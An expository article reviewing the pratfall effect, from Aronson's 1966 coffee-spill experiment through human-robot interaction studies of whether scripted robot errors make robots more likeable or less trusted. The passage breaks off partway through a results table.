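# The pratfall effect with robots: why faulty robots are sometimes liked more

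## The pratfall effect in people and how robot studies measure liking

The pratfall effect is a claim from social psychology that people like a very able person more after a small blunder, but like an average person less after the same blunder. Aronson, Willerman and Floyd (1966) reported the first experiment on it in *The effect of a pratfall on increasing interpersonal attractiveness*, using a spilled cup of coffee as the blunder. About half a century later, researchers in human–robot interaction began to test whether something similar holds for robots. Some found that people liked a faulty robot more than a faultless one, while others found no difference or the reverse.

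Suppose a small robot in a laboratory offers a visitor a pen but lets go too early. The visitor laughs, picks the pen up, and ten minutes later gives the robot the top mark for friendliness on a questionnaire. The visitor might have rated a flawless robot just as highly, so researchers need ratings from people who met a flawless robot to tell whether the mistake made a difference. The high mark also doesn't show that the visitor wants the robot to drop pens. This matters to anyone building a robot that learns from smiles and laughter, because a laugh straight after the mistake could teach the robot to repeat it.

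### The coffee experiment

Aronson and colleagues conjectured that a superior person may seem superhuman and therefore remote, and that a clumsy moment makes such a person more human and so more attractive. To test this, they had 48 male students at the University of Minnesota each listen to one of four tapes of a candidate for the quiz programme College Bowl answering difficult questions. On two of the tapes, the candidate got 92 per cent of the answers right and then described a distinguished school career, both in class and outside it. On the other two, he got 30 per cent right and described average grades and few other activities. On one tape of each pair, he also spilled his coffee and apologised. The researchers converted the students' impressions of him into an attraction score that could fall below zero.

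| Candidate | Mean attraction, no blunder | Mean attraction, coffee spilled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able (92% correct) | 20.8 | 30.2 | +9.4 |
| Mediocre (30% correct) | 17.8 | −2.5 | −20.3 |

Statisticians call this pattern an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor (the blunder) depends on the level of another (ability). Its size is the difference between the two changes, here 9.4 − (−20.3) = 29.7 points. If the spill had lowered both candidates' scores by ten points, or raised both by ten, the interaction would have been zero. The pratfall effect is a claim about the interaction, so a full test needs all four groups. An experiment that compares only able people, with and without a blunder, covers just the top row of the table. It can show that a blunder helped, but not that the benefit depended on ability. The same limit applies to any study that compares a faulty robot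 with a faultless one and includes no mediocre robot.

About two-thirds of those 29.7 points come from the bottom row, where the mediocre candidate's score fell. The paper is famous for the top row, where the able candidate's score rose after the blunder, but that rise was not statistically significant on its own (t = 1.45, where t is the difference between two means divided by its standard error). If the spill had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 15 times in 100. The usual threshold is 5 in 100. The t value implies a standard error of about 6.5 points, so the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 22. The drop in the mediocre candidate's score was more than three times that standard error, so if the scores in those two groups varied to a similar degree, the drop was a much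 firmer result than the able candidate's rise.

The rise may still be real. An even split of 48 students leaves only 12 for each tape, and groups that small often miss a real effect. The rise is roughly 0.6 of a standard deviation, and an experiment would need about 45 listeners per tape to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size. But the results leave the conjecture about superhuman people less well supported. It accounts for the able candidate's gain, which is the weaker of the two results, and gives no obvious reason why a mediocre man should lose twenty points for spilling coffee. Whether it could apply to a robot, which has no humanity to reveal, is a separate question. Averaged across both candidates, the spill lowered attraction by about five points, a less favourable result for blunders than the effect's reputation suggests.

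### Later experiments with people

Aronson returned to the subject with Robert Helmreich and James LeFan in *To err is humanizing—sometimes* (1970), a study of 120 men that also examined the observer's self-esteem. Overall, the blunder lowered liking. It made the able person more liked only among men of average self-esteem, while men with high or low self-esteem preferred the able person who had not blundered. One proposed explanation comes from social comparison theory, which holds that people assess themselves against others they see as similar. A man with high self-esteem may see the able candidate as a peer and feel uncomfortable when that peer blunders.

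The finding is plausible, but it is based on few people. If the men were evenly divided by three levels of self-esteem, two levels of ability, and blunder or no blunder, each group had ten men, and the gain among observers with average self-esteem came from comparing ten men with ten others. A result that appears in one subgroup out of three also needs to be repeated with a new sample before it deserves much weight, because testing more subgroups makes a chance result more likely.

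In *When similarity "hurts"* (1972), David Mettee and Paul Wilkins varied the size of the blunder by changing how the people on the recording reacted. In the minor version, listeners heard a cup go over and the candidate's anguish. In the major version, the interviewer turned hostile and the candidate apologised profusely. After the minor blunder, liking for the able candidate was almost unchanged, though slightly lower, and respect for him fell a little. Liking for him rose only after the major one. The less able candidate was liked less after either blunder, especially the major one. Blundering therefore still affected able and less able people differently, but the gain in liking came from the larger blunder, whereas the effect is usually described as following a small one. The interviewer's hostility may also have contributed, since listeners could easily have felt sympathy for an able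 man under attack over a spilled drink, whatever they thought of his clumsiness.

The participants who rated the blunderer in the 1966 and 1970 experiments were all men. *To Err Is Humanizing*, a June 1972 newspaper report by Grimes, describes a study by Kay Deaux of Purdue University that included both sexes. Deaux showed 193 students filmed interviews with an applicant for an important university post. Each student watched one of eight films, which covered every combination of high or low competence, blunder or no blunder, and male or female applicant. Students preferred the applicant who blundered only when the applicant was of their own sex. Among men, this held mainly for highly competent applicants, as the pratfall effect would predict. Among women, the preference was stronger for applicants of low competence, contrary to the prediction. Deaux suggested that people may identify more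 readily with their own sex, may be less tolerant of errors by someone with whom they cannot fully empathise, or may hold idealised expectations of the other sex that leave no room for a blunder. Dividing the students by sex as well gives sixteen groups of about a dozen each, so the finer contrasts are no more reliable than those from 1970.

Jones's (1987) doctoral dissertation, *Competence and transcendence in interpersonal attraction*, kept the College Bowl setting but replaced the coffee spill with a computer miscue and varied whether the person was incompetent, competent or superior. Participants rated how much they liked, respected and admired each person. The blunder raised all three ratings for the incompetent and competent people, but not for the superior person. If "superior" corresponds to Aronson's 92 per cent candidate, this nearly reverses the original result, because the gain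 went to people who had no superhuman image to soften.

Jones also tested the opposite of a blunder, an unusually skilled act that he called transcendence and staged as a flash of insight. It raised liking for the incompetent and the competent person, but again not for the superior one. Blunders had the same effect on the same people, so humanising is a poor explanation for it. Perhaps any striking event makes an unremarkable person more interesting, or perhaps the superior person's ratings were already too high to rise much. Jones classified blunders as central if they involve the skill on which observers are judging the person, and peripheral if they do not. Spilling coffee during a quiz is peripheral, and Jones proposed that peripheral blunders were more likely to attract people to the blunderer.

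None of these studies had the safeguards that psychologists now expect, such as preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data so that they can't pick whichever comparison happened to work. The 1966 experiment appears to have no preregistered replication with human targets. FORRT, an organisation that promotes open and reproducible research, maintains an atlas of more than 4,400 findings and the attempts to repeat them. The pratfall papers are not among the 11 entries in its *Studies published in the 1960s* or the 64 in its *Studies published in the 1970s*. Their absence is only weak evidence that no such replication exists, because the atlas is incomplete, as FORRT acknowledges in *Has this study been replicated?*

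The closest thing to a modern test was a by-product of research on pride. In *Does incidental pride increase competency evaluation of others who appear careless?*, Saito, Motoki and colleagues (2019) gave 79 students at Tohoku University in Japan short descriptions of three smart people. One had carelessly spilled coffee on the floor, which the researchers classed as a small blunder. Another had carelessly spilled it all over himself, which they classed as a big blunder. The third, included as the no-blunder comparison, was covered in coffee because someone had bumped into him. The students rated each person's competence, warmth and attractiveness on seven-point scales. The average across these ratings was 4.83 for the small blunderer, 4.59 for the blameless person and 4.37 for the big blunderer.

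The small blunder thus had an advantage of about a fifth of a standard deviation over no blunder, as the pratfall effect predicts, but this is weak support. Every participant read about the small blunder first and the blameless person last, so order could account for some of the gap. All three people were smart, so the experiment could not test whether the effect depends on ability. The character who carelessly spilled coffee over himself, the one closest to the classic pratfall, came out worst. Saito and colleagues suggested that their results might differ from earlier work because listeners to the old tapes had heard the blunderer's distress, while their own participants had only read a sentence. They then ran two preregistered online experiments, with 108 and 290 people, but these concerned pride, and they did not report an effect of the blunder in either.

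There is better evidence that the blunderer's reaction matters. Goksel, Sezer and Berman ran six preregistered studies with 3,204 participants, summarised in Neuroscience News' *Laughing at Your Blunders Beats Embarrassment*. Participants read about mishaps such as walking into a glass door at a party, then learned or saw how the person had reacted. People who laughed at their own harmless mistakes came across as warmer, more competent and more authentic than those who looked embarrassed. As the harm to others increased, the advantage of laughing shrank or reversed. The experiments compared only reactions to blunders, so they don't show whether the mishap itself helped. They do show that observers' judgements depend on the harm done and the behaviour that follows, and a robot's designers have to decide on both.

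### Errors, hidden operators and questionnaires

Robot researchers therefore started with a well-known effect that had mixed evidence behind it, and they had to devise their own equivalents of the spilled coffee. A robot error, also called a mistake or a failure, is behaviour that fails at the task or departs from what the person expects. A social norm violation is an error that breaks the expected course of an interaction, such as interrupting or staying silent when the robot should answer. A technical failure is an error that people see as a malfunction, such as a failed grasp or a speech loop, in which the robot keeps repeating the same words. Nicole Mirnig and colleagues in Salzburg used this division in one of the best-known studies of faulty robots. The boundary depends on the observer as well as the robot, since one person may take a long silence for rudeness and another for a crash.

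Either kind can also be a task-relevant error, which damages the result the person wants from the robot. A robot that repeats a greeting three times has malfunctioned without harming anyone, but one that repeats a step of a recipe and skips the next spoils the meal. Jones's distinction between peripheral and central blunders is similar, but it was based on the skill being observed rather than on what the observer stood to lose.

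Genuine malfunctions are hard to use in an experiment because they happen at irregular times and in varying forms. Many researchers instead run a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person controls a robot that participants believe is autonomous. The operator can make the robot drop the same object at the same point for every participant in one group and for nobody in the other. The method also lets researchers study conversations that the robot could not manage by itself. However, the competence that participants see is partly the operator's, which matters because the pratfall effect is supposed to depend on competence. The errors are also scripted, usually with safety and good taste in mind, so they may be milder or funnier than the faults of a robot in ordinary use. Participants who suspect a hidden operator may also be judging a person's performance rather than a machine's.

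Robot studies often measure liking with the Godspeed scales, which Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2009) introduced in *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety* so that researchers could compare findings across experiments. Each item is a semantic differential, a pair of opposite words with five steps between them. *Artificial Empathy Classification* (2023), a survey of methods for building and testing empathetic machines, lists five items for anthropomorphism (how human-like the robot seems), six for animacy (how alive it seems), five for likeability, five for perceived intelligence and three for perceived safety. The likeability items run from dislike to like, unfriendly to friendly, unkind to kind, unpleasant to pleasant and awful to nice, and one of the intelligence items runs from incompetent to competent.

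Researchers usually average the items of a scale, so a robot's likeability score lies between 1 and 5. If everyone in one group rated one likeability item one step higher, that group's average score would rise by 0.2. A difference that small can be real, but detecting it reliably takes far more people than the dozen per group in the early pratfall experiments.

Assessments of the scales have been mixed. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024) noted that the original paper reported reliability, which is whether a scale's items give consistent answers. They found no test in that paper of factor structure, which would show whether the items really fall into five groups, or of validity, which would show whether the scales measure what they are meant to. *Warmth and Competence to Predict Human Preference of Robot Behavior* (2020) cites a later analysis of 215 people's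 answers in which the likeability and perceived-intelligence items mostly separated into independent factors, but several anthropomorphism and animacy items fell into each other's groups. According to *How Can I Assist You Today?* (2024), Bartneck reported in 2023 that every scale except perceived safety had satisfactory validity and reliability. That study, which compared a humanoid robot with a virtual avatar, left out the perceived safety scale.

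For research on robot errors, the most useful of these results is the separation of likeability from perceived intelligence. Participants can rate a robot as less competent after a mistake but just as pleasant, or more so, and the questionnaire can record both judgements. The overlap between anthropomorphism and animacy is less helpful, because a researcher who wants to show that a mistake made a robot seem more human may have shown only that it seemed more alive.

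Likeability is how pleasant, friendly and likeable people rate the robot as a whole. Approval is the judgement that a particular action was good and that the robot should repeat it. The Godspeed scales do not measure approval, because none of their 24 items refers to a particular action by the robot. Of these items, 21 describe the robot and the three on safety describe the participant's own emotional state. The scales also do not directly measure preference, meaning which robot a person would choose to meet again, and *Warmth and Competence to Predict Human Preference of Robot Behavior* treats the link between such ratings and preference as an open question. *How Can I Assist You Today?* followed its questionnaire with interviews to learn the reasoning behind participants' marks. In the example of the visitor and the dropped pen, a researcher would likewise have to ask about the drop.

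## The case that mistakes make robots more likeable

The best-known argument that mistakes can help a robot comes from *To Err Is Robot* (Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues, 2017) and starts with what people expect of machines. Many people know robots mainly from the media, where they usually look faultless, and their experience with phones and televisions leads them to expect technology to work. A television with faulty sound would not last long on the market, but people also treat a social robot as a conversation partner. If Aronson and colleagues were right that superior people can seem remote, a seemingly perfect robot may seem remote too, and a mistake could make it seem more human and easier to like.

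Social robots still go wrong, and researchers often disregard or exclude the parts of experiments where they do. Mirnig and colleagues thought this wasteful, since designers need to know how people respond to a robot that fails. They had already analysed recordings of robots that failed by accident and used them to distinguish social norm violations from technical failures. For the 2017 experiment, they made a robot fail on purpose and compared it with one that did not fail.

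### Eight scripted errors

The 45 participants were mostly university students with little or no experience of robots, and their average age was 26. Each met a NAO, a small humanoid robot, which stood on a desk about a metre and a half away. In this Wizard of Oz study, an operator hidden behind a bookshelf controlled the robot. It made no errors with 24 participants and eight errors in about twelve minutes with each of the other 21.

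The session began with an interview in which the robot asked ten questions, most of them about robots. It then gave the participant ten small tasks with LEGO bricks, such as building a tower or a bridge. The first three questions and the first two tasks never contained an error, so everyone began with a robot that worked. The remaining questions and tasks came in random order. The table lists the eight errors and, for each one, the average number of visible reactions, such as a laugh or a glance, per filmed participant who noticed it.

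| Part | What the robot did | Type of error | Reactions per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | Stayed silent for 15 seconds | Social norm violation | 1.69 |
| Interview | Cut the participant off after 2.5 seconds | Social norm violation | 1.44 |
| Interview | Stopped in the middle of the word "interacted" | Technical failure | 0.95 |
| Interview | Repeated a sentence six times | Technical failure | 1.63 |
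| LEGO | Told the participant to throw three blocks on the floor | Social norm violation | 1.16 |
| LEGO | Stayed silent for 15 seconds | Social norm violation | 1.00 |
| LEGO | Got stuck on the word "yellow" | Technical failure | 2.00 |
| LEGO | Tried repeatedly to grasp a LEGO board and failed | Technical failure | 2.63 |

Mirnig and colleagues based most of the robot's errors on accidental failures in their earlier recordings, which makes the errors more realistic than ones invented for the laboratory. The researchers described them as unrelated to the task. A participant might have to wait or offer the robot the board several times, but lost nothing of value.

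The researchers predicted that people would find the faulty robot more likeable, more human-like and less intelligent than the flawless one. They measured all three with the Godspeed scales, and the results supported only the prediction about likeability. The faulty robot scored 4.30 out of 5 for likeability and the flawless one 3.93, a difference just inside the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.044). That difference is equivalent to each person who met the faulty robot rating it one step higher on about two of the five likeability items.

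Perceived intelligence hardly differed, at 3.33 for the faulty robot and 3.23 for the flawless one (p = 0.723). This supports the case for imperfect robots, because eight mistakes in twelve minutes did not measurably lower the robot's perceived competence. Mirnig and colleagues had not expected this result, and suggested that the errors may have been too unrelated to the task to matter.

The prediction was that a mistake would make a robot seem more human and therefore more likeable. Participants did like the faulty robot more, but it scored lower for human-likeness, at 1.97 compared with 2.33 for the flawless robot. That difference was about as large as the gap in likeability, though it was not statistically significant (p = 0.109). Nothing in their ratings suggests that participants found the faulty robot more human.

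Mirnig and colleagues concluded that the pratfall effect applies to robots, and proposed more broadly that mistakes can make any social actor, human or robotic, more likeable. This broader version drops the condition about ability, which their experiment could not test because it had no mediocre robot. It is also unclear whether the NAO counted as a superior robot, since even people who saw it make no mistakes rated its intelligence only slightly above the midpoint of the scale.

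The extra liking also seems to have been specific to this robot. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their negative attitudes to robots in general before and after the session. Their answers did not change significantly, and the two groups did not differ significantly after the session.

### Laughter, glances and thrown blocks

People liked the faulty robot even though they noticed its mistakes. All 21 people in that group either reacted visibly or mentioned the mistakes in the closing interview. When a researcher asked what they had thought when the robot made a mistake, ten said something positive and seven something negative. Those who responded positively called the mistakes funny or friendly, and one was glad that the robot had not made it look as though the participant was at fault. Complaints included that the mistakes were unpleasant or confusing, and one person had feared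 being the cause of the problem. When asked what they would change about the interaction, seven participants named the faulty behaviour.

One participant who answered favourably said that a completely smooth interaction would have been scary because it would have been too human-like. This participant, at least, welcomed the mistakes because they kept the robot recognisably a machine, which is at odds with the idea that errors make a robot seem more human.

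The researchers also counted people's reactions on video. They had usable recordings of 19 of the 21 participants, in which the robot made 152 errors. In 11 cases the participant did not recognise the behaviour as an error, usually because they were still busy with their bricks during a long silence. In another 19 the participant showed no reaction towards the robot. The remaining 122 errors produced 224 reactions, more than half of which were shifts of gaze (69) or smiles and laughter (59).

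Smiles and laughter were about equally common after both types of error, with 29 after social norm violations and 30 after technical failures. Gaze shifts were more common after technical failures (43) than after social norm violations (26). Mirnig and colleagues had found the opposite in their earlier recordings, so they concluded that a gaze shift may indicate an error but not yet its type.

The 59 smiles and laughs may not all have been signs of enjoyment. When the robot told people to throw blocks on the floor, many laughed or looked around, which Mirnig and colleagues took as a sign of slight discomfort. The researchers also counted reactions only in the group that met the faulty robot, so there is no record of how often people smiled at a NAO that worked perfectly.

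All 19 people on video still obeyed that order. Seventeen threw the blocks, and two bent down and placed them on the floor. Participants were also patient with the failed grasp. They had to say "grasp!" to make the robot close its hands, and they gave the command about four times on average, with some trying seven times. This tolerance is consistent with people warming to the robot, but people in a laboratory also tend to do what the experiment seems to require, and Mirnig and colleagues acknowledged that the novelty of meeting a robot may have kept participants patient.

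During the LEGO session, the robot asked participants to show their mood by making a face out of bricks. Most people made a happy face whether they met the faulty robot or the flawless one, and there was no apparent difference between the groups. Mirnig and colleagues counted the happy faces in the faulty group among the signs that a faulty social robot is a more natural one, but the similar result in the other group makes them weaker evidence than the researchers suggested.

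### Gestures that contradicted speech

An earlier result seemed to agree with that of Mirnig and colleagues. In *To Err is Human(-like)*, published in the *International Journal of Social Robotics* in 2013, Salem, Eyssel and colleagues tested 62 people aged 20 to 61 at Bielefeld University in Germany. They were studying how a robot's gestures affect what people think of it, and were surprised to find that wrong gestures had a benefit.

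Participants had to unpack nine kitchen items for a friend who was moving house. A humanoid robot made by Honda told them where each item belonged. In one group, the robot spoke without moving. In another, it added 21 gestures that matched its words. In the third, it also made 21 gestures, but 11 of them did not match its words. For example, it might say "put it up there" while pointing down. Everyone heard the same spoken instructions, which were sufficient on their own. Each session lasted about five minutes.

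| Measure | Speech only | Matching gestures | Partly mismatched gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeability (1–5) | 3.69 | 3.92 | 4.36 |
| Human-likeness (1–5) | 1.98 | 2.15 | 2.55 |
| Wish to live with the robot (1–5) | 2.63 | 2.95 | 3.90 |
| Items not put in the right place | 2.78% | 2.65% | 11.12% |

The robot with mismatched gestures got the best ratings on every measure, even though it made people worse at their task. An error rate of 11 per cent means that the average person in this group failed to put one of the nine items in the right place, about four times the rate in the other groups. Participants knew they had done badly, because they also rated their own competence lower. The mismatched gestures were task-relevant errors, so this result supports the case more strongly than one from a robot that stutters over the word "yellow". Several people told the experimenter afterwards that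 the robot was "cheeky" or had been trying to fool them.

The robot with mismatched gestures scored 0.44 points higher on likeability than the robot with matching gestures, but the difference was not statistically significant. This comparison matters most for robot errors because the two robots differed only in whether they got their gestures right. The significant difference was between the robot with mismatched gestures and the one that only spoke. Those two differed in movement as well as errors, since the second robot stood still throughout, and people may simply prefer a robot that moves. Salem and colleagues nevertheless wrote that people favoured partly mismatched gestures over fully matching ones. Their averages point that way, and with about 20 people in each group they could easily have missed a real difference of this size, so the result is best described as a promising trend.

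The researchers measured likeability by averaging ratings of how polite, sympathetic and humble the robot seemed, instead of using the Godspeed score. Someone might well call a robot humble because it had pointed the wrong way, without finding it any more pleasant. The question about living with the robot avoids that problem. On that question, the robot with mismatched gestures scored almost a full point higher than the one with matching gestures, a difference the researchers reported as right at the threshold of significance (p = 0.05).

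The erring robot scored higher on likeability in both experiments, but Salem and colleagues, unlike Mirnig and colleagues, found that it also seemed more human. This second difference was significant only in comparison with the motionless robot. Salem and colleagues suggested that people may have credited an unpredictable robot with intentions, or may have seen its wrong gestures as human imperfections.

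Mirnig and colleagues cited several other experiments in support. Ragni and colleagues found that people enjoyed competing against a robot more when it made errors, although they thought it less competent. Short and colleagues had a robot cheat at rock–paper–scissors and found that people engaged with it more than with a robot that played fair. Gompei and Umemuro reported that slips of the tongue late in a conversation might make a robot seem more familiar, but that early slips might make it seem less sincere. Enjoyment, engagement and familiarity are related to likeability but are not the same thing, since people can enjoy a game with an opponent they do not much like.

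### Forgetful, boastful and clumsy robots

The experiments with NAO and the Honda robot all lasted minutes, but a companion robot has to remain good company for months. Biswas and Murray, at the University of Lincoln in England, started from that problem. They thought human company feels natural partly because people forget things, misjudge one another, brag and make excuses, and that people may find it hard to relate to a robot with perfect recall and unvarying manners. They therefore gave robots imitations of human cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in judgement, and had people meet the robots more than once.

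Their first robot, ERWIN, was a head about 40 centimetres tall that could look happy, sad, surprised, angry or shocked. It chatted with 30 people on three occasions at least a week apart. At the first meeting it collected names, hobbies and favourite foods. It remembered these correctly at one of the later meetings and got them wrong at the other. For example, it might greet someone as Dave, insist that they had given that name last time, and then suggest that it must have been thinking of somebody who looked similar. Half the participants met the forgetful version first.

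Across 11 questions, each marked from 1 to 10, the forgetful robot averaged about 8 and the accurate one about 4.3. However, one question asked how often ERWIN had made the participant chuckle and how good that was. A robot that muddles names for comic effect will do well on that question, so the scores reflect how entertaining the conversation was more than how people regarded the robot.

The next robot was MyKeepon, a small yellow toy that dances and makes noises. The accurate version jumped as many times as the participant clapped. The biased version often miscounted, acted overjoyed when it was right and miserable when it was wrong, and sometimes stopped responding. People again preferred the biased version, but only by about 3 points on the total score for 14 questions, or roughly a fifth of a point per question. The account of the procedure is also inconsistent. In one place the order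 of the two versions is random, but in another everyone met the accurate version first.

Biswas and Murray then tested MARC, a 3D-printed humanoid, with 70 people. MARC had four versions: a plain one, a forgetful one, a moody one that stayed cheerful or gloomy whatever the participant said, and an overconfident one that dismissed people's favourite music and told them what to listen to instead. Thirty people met every version, while the other forty met a single version three times, with ten people for each. Among those who met only one version, the plain robot averaged 3.75 on a seven-point scale of rapport, compared with 5.34 for the forgetful robot, 5.00 for the overconfident one and 4.57 for the moody one.

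In the last experiment, MARC played rock–paper–scissors with 45 people over three meetings at least a week apart. One version bragged when it won, made excuses when it lost, and sometimes accused the participant of cheating. Participants said in interviews that they found the accusations surprising and very entertaining, and that the robot behaved like their friends. This version differed little at the first meeting from a plain one that only announced the result. After that, the plain version's average score fell from 21.75 to 14.76, while the boastful version's fell less, from 23.34 to 20.33. People who played the plain version enjoyed the game at first, but said that it became less enjoyable after a few rounds and that the robot's replies were mechanical.

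This is the most useful part of the Lincoln work for the case in favour of mistakes, because it suggests that an imperfect robot can stay appealing after the novelty of the first meeting wears off. But the plain versions of MARC were a weak comparison. They answered most remarks with "Okay" or a brief compliment and moved on, leaving the participant one chance to reply. The biased versions gave opinions, argued and kept the topic going. People may have preferred them because they were more interesting to talk to, whether or not they made mistakes.

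One result suggests that personality, rather than mistakes, made the robots more likeable. The rock-paper-scissors experiment included a third version of MARC, which joked about winning and losing and encouraged the participant to play on. It made no more mistakes than the plain version but, like the version that did, it scored higher. To isolate the effect of mistakes, the researchers would have needed a robot that was equally talkative and expressive but got its facts right. Without that comparison, the experiments are good evidence for giving companion robots a personality, but much weaker evidence for having them make mistakes.

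Unplanned mistakes can have a similar appeal. In *Exploring Teens as Robot Operators, Users and Witnesses in the Wild*, Björling, Thomas and colleagues (2020) worked with 62 teenagers at four public high schools in the US Pacific Northwest, with the long-term aim of developing a robot that could help pupils with stress. In small groups, one teenager told a robot a story about stress, another controlled the robot, and the rest watched. Some groups used a boxy robot that could speak, and others used Blossom, a soft, crochet-covered robot that could only move.

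The operators were beginners and made mistakes. One wanted the speaking robot to respond to a story with "Wow", but it said "Wow, wow, wow, wow". Others, who steered Blossom by tilting a phone, tilted it too far and sent the robot spinning right round. The researchers expected that repeated mistakes might annoy people, but in many cases they seemed to have the opposite effect, and the whole group smiled or laughed. One boy said that being a little hard to control made Blossom seem a bit more real. By contrast, a robot that worked exactly as intended put a classmate off when its operator had it advise them to study more next time. The classmate replied that the advice was not really needed.

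These are observations rather than a test, since no group used a robot that made no mistakes. The teenagers also knew that a classmate was controlling the robot, and they could often see that classmate. When the robot spun round, they may have been laughing with a friend who had pressed the wrong thing. Björling and colleagues described this as a connection between people, because a mistake revealed the human behind the robot. An autonomous robot has no human operator, so its mistakes might not be as charming.

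### Designing with imperfection in mind

Researchers who hold this view differ on how far it should shape robot design. Biswas and Murray go furthest: they want social robots to have human-like faults and make the mistakes that people commonly make. Salem and colleagues thought their result could change how designers imagine the perfect companion, but said much would depend on whether the robot's accuracy was vital and on how long and how often people used it.

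Mirnig and colleagues advised designers to build social robots with possible imperfections in mind and to avoid giving the impression that a robot never fails. They did not recommend adding errors to a robot that works. Since current robots will fail anyway, they wanted designers to enable a robot to notice from people's reactions that something has gone wrong, say so, and try to fix it. They limited this advice to settings where little is at stake, and wrote that applications that affect safety must run without defects under all circumstances.

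Much of this is sensible whether or not mistakes make robots more likeable, because a robot that can recover from an error is better than one that cannot. The likeability result also suggests that an occasional harmless failure need not spoil the relationship. It gives less support to the recovery plan itself, because the experiment did not compare a robot that acknowledged its mistakes with one that carried on regardless.

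In *Designing with Fallibility*, Muravyov and Cila (2026), researchers at Delft University of Technology, question the approach of treating robot failure as material for design. They draw on feminist technoscience, which studies whose knowledge counts in science and engineering and whose interests it serves. They examined prominent work on robot failure, including that of Mirnig and colleagues, for unstated assumptions, but did not run an experiment or survey every study. Their criticism therefore concerns how designers use the likeability scores and does not dispute the scores themselves.

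Muravyov and Cila object first that designers and researchers usually decide what counts as a failure and what would fix it. Users supply data through their glances, laughter and head movements, but seldom get to say what the problem was. Yet one event can mean different things to different people. On several American university campuses, students played pranks on delivery robots, treated them as characters or signed a petition against them. The designers mostly responded by adding lights, polite voice messages and signals of what the robot was about to do. Muravyov and Cila argue that these responses dealt with the surface of the interaction and ignored whether people wanted the robots there at all.

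Another objection is that failures create work for other people. When a robot malfunctions in a care home, staff often have to restart it, explain what happened and calm a confused resident. Discussions of users' patience and tolerance can leave out this work, and so do the experiments in favour of mistakes. Their participants met a robot for a few minutes, with a researcher on hand to deal with anything serious. Nobody had to look after the robot on a busy shift, so the high ratings come from people who enjoyed the mistakes but didn't have to deal with the consequences.

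Muravyov and Cila also argue that research methods help shape the world in which robots later operate. Owners of robot vacuum cleaners tidy the floor beforehand because the machine cannot cope otherwise, and assumptions made in a laboratory can similarly carry over into ordinary life. They apply this to the proposal that robots should detect their own errors by reading people's reactions. Recording a participant's face is a way to gather data in an experiment, but a robot that constantly watches faces for signs of trouble in a workplace or hospital may amount to surveillance. This directly challenges the recovery plan of Mirnig and colleagues, which depends on such watching. Defenders of the plan could reply that a robot able to notice its own failures would spare staff some of the work of dealing with them. Both points can be true, and their relative weight will depend on where the robot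 is and whether the people around it have agreed to be watched.

Finally, Muravyov and Cila object to the assumption that every failure is a chance to improve the robot. Researchers often study errors because errors reduce acceptance or cost money, and this focus may lead them to treat a user's reluctance as an obstacle to overcome. Muravyov and Cila argue that some failures are evidence that a robot does not suit a place or a task, and that the right response may be not to build or deploy it. They observe that currently only failures that immediately threaten physical safety tend to count as categorically unacceptable. Mirnig and colleagues set a similar limit, which does not cover a robot that injures nobody but regularly distresses the people it is supposed to help.

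## The case that mistakes make robots less liked and less trusted

Most people use a robot to get something done, and the case against the pratfall effect starts from the trouble its mistakes cause them. If a delivery robot brings the wrong parcel, somebody has to notice, send it back and wait, and will probably check the label next time. A stuttering robot may amuse a visitor who wanted nothing from it, but people who rely on a robot will resent its failures, and good manners won't make up for them. Manners may even do harm, because a robot that talks and gestures like a capable person leads people to expect the same abilities.

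This argument claims that mistakes make people like a robot less and trust it less, where trust means being willing to rely on the robot to do what it should. The evidence is much stronger for the claim about trust.

### The wrong can of soda

An early test came from research on customer service, where a failure often drives customers to a competitor. In *Gracefully Mitigating Breakdowns in Robotic Services*, Lee, Kiesler and colleagues (2010) surveyed 317 people online. Each person watched a 30-second video of one of two service robots, then read a story in which Chris, who has a knee injury, asks the robot for a can of Coke. The robot brings the Coke in some versions and a Sprite in the others.

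When the robot brought the wrong drink and did nothing to make up for it, the average rating of the service fell from 4.64 to 2.32 out of 5. Participants' estimate of how willing Chris would be to use the service again fell from 4.61 to 2.58. Ratings of the robot's competence fell from 4.01 to 3.01, and trust in it fell from 3.81 to 2.86.

These are large losses for a small mistake, and the method probably exaggerated them. The story contained only one delivery, so when the robot got it wrong, participants had no example of it succeeding. The robot's reply may also have counted against it. In both versions it answered Chris with "OK", which is a normal response to thanks but a curt one to "I wanted a Coke". Lee and colleagues acknowledged that people might react differently to a real robot.

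In some versions, the robot warned Chris beforehand that it might have trouble telling Coke from other sodas. Among people who read about the wrong drink, this warning raised ratings of trust from 2.73 to 3.01 and of competence from 3.03 to 3.27. This fits the idea that mistakes lower ratings partly by disappointing expectations. But the warning barely changed how likely participants thought Chris was to use the service again (2.94 without it and 2.97 with it), perhaps because Chris still got the wrong drink.

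Later studies, including *Analysis of Reactions Towards Failures and Recovery Strategies for Autonomous Robots* (Brooks, Begum and Yanco, 2016), examined how people react to failures and what a robot can do afterwards. *Perceived Failure Severity of Domestic Robots* (2025) applied a language model to 8,306 online customer reviews of robot vacuum cleaners to improve the classification of failures. Reviewers live with a robot's faults, unlike participants in a survey or a short laboratory session. However, a vacuum cleaner has little of the social behaviour that might make people forgive a humanoid.

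### Politeness and correctness

In *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors*, Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues (2026) tested whether people are more forgiving of a robot's mistakes when it is courteous. The participants were 59 engineering students, all Hebrew speakers and mostly in their mid-twenties. Thirty of them worked with a small robot arm that fetched coloured cubes, which the students stacked to match a pattern on a screen. The other 29 sent a wheeled robot through a three-room maze, watching through its camera, to collect three letters that spelled a word.

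Both robots communicated through text on a screen. The polite versions followed three rules from the linguist Robin Lakoff: don't impose, give options and be friendly. They greeted the participant with "Shalom!", introduced themselves by name and let the participant choose the next cube or room by pressing a coloured button. The strict versions gave instructions and made the choices themselves, but they were not rude.

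Each participant used four versions of one robot, which was either polite or strict and either made mistakes or didn't. After using each version, they answered two questions each about their enjoyment, satisfaction and trust, on five-point scales. The table shows the median ratings.

| Version | Arm: enjoyment | Arm: satisfaction | Arm: trust | Maze robot: enjoyment | Maze robot: satisfaction | Maze robot: trust |
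|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite, correct | 4.50 | 4.50 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
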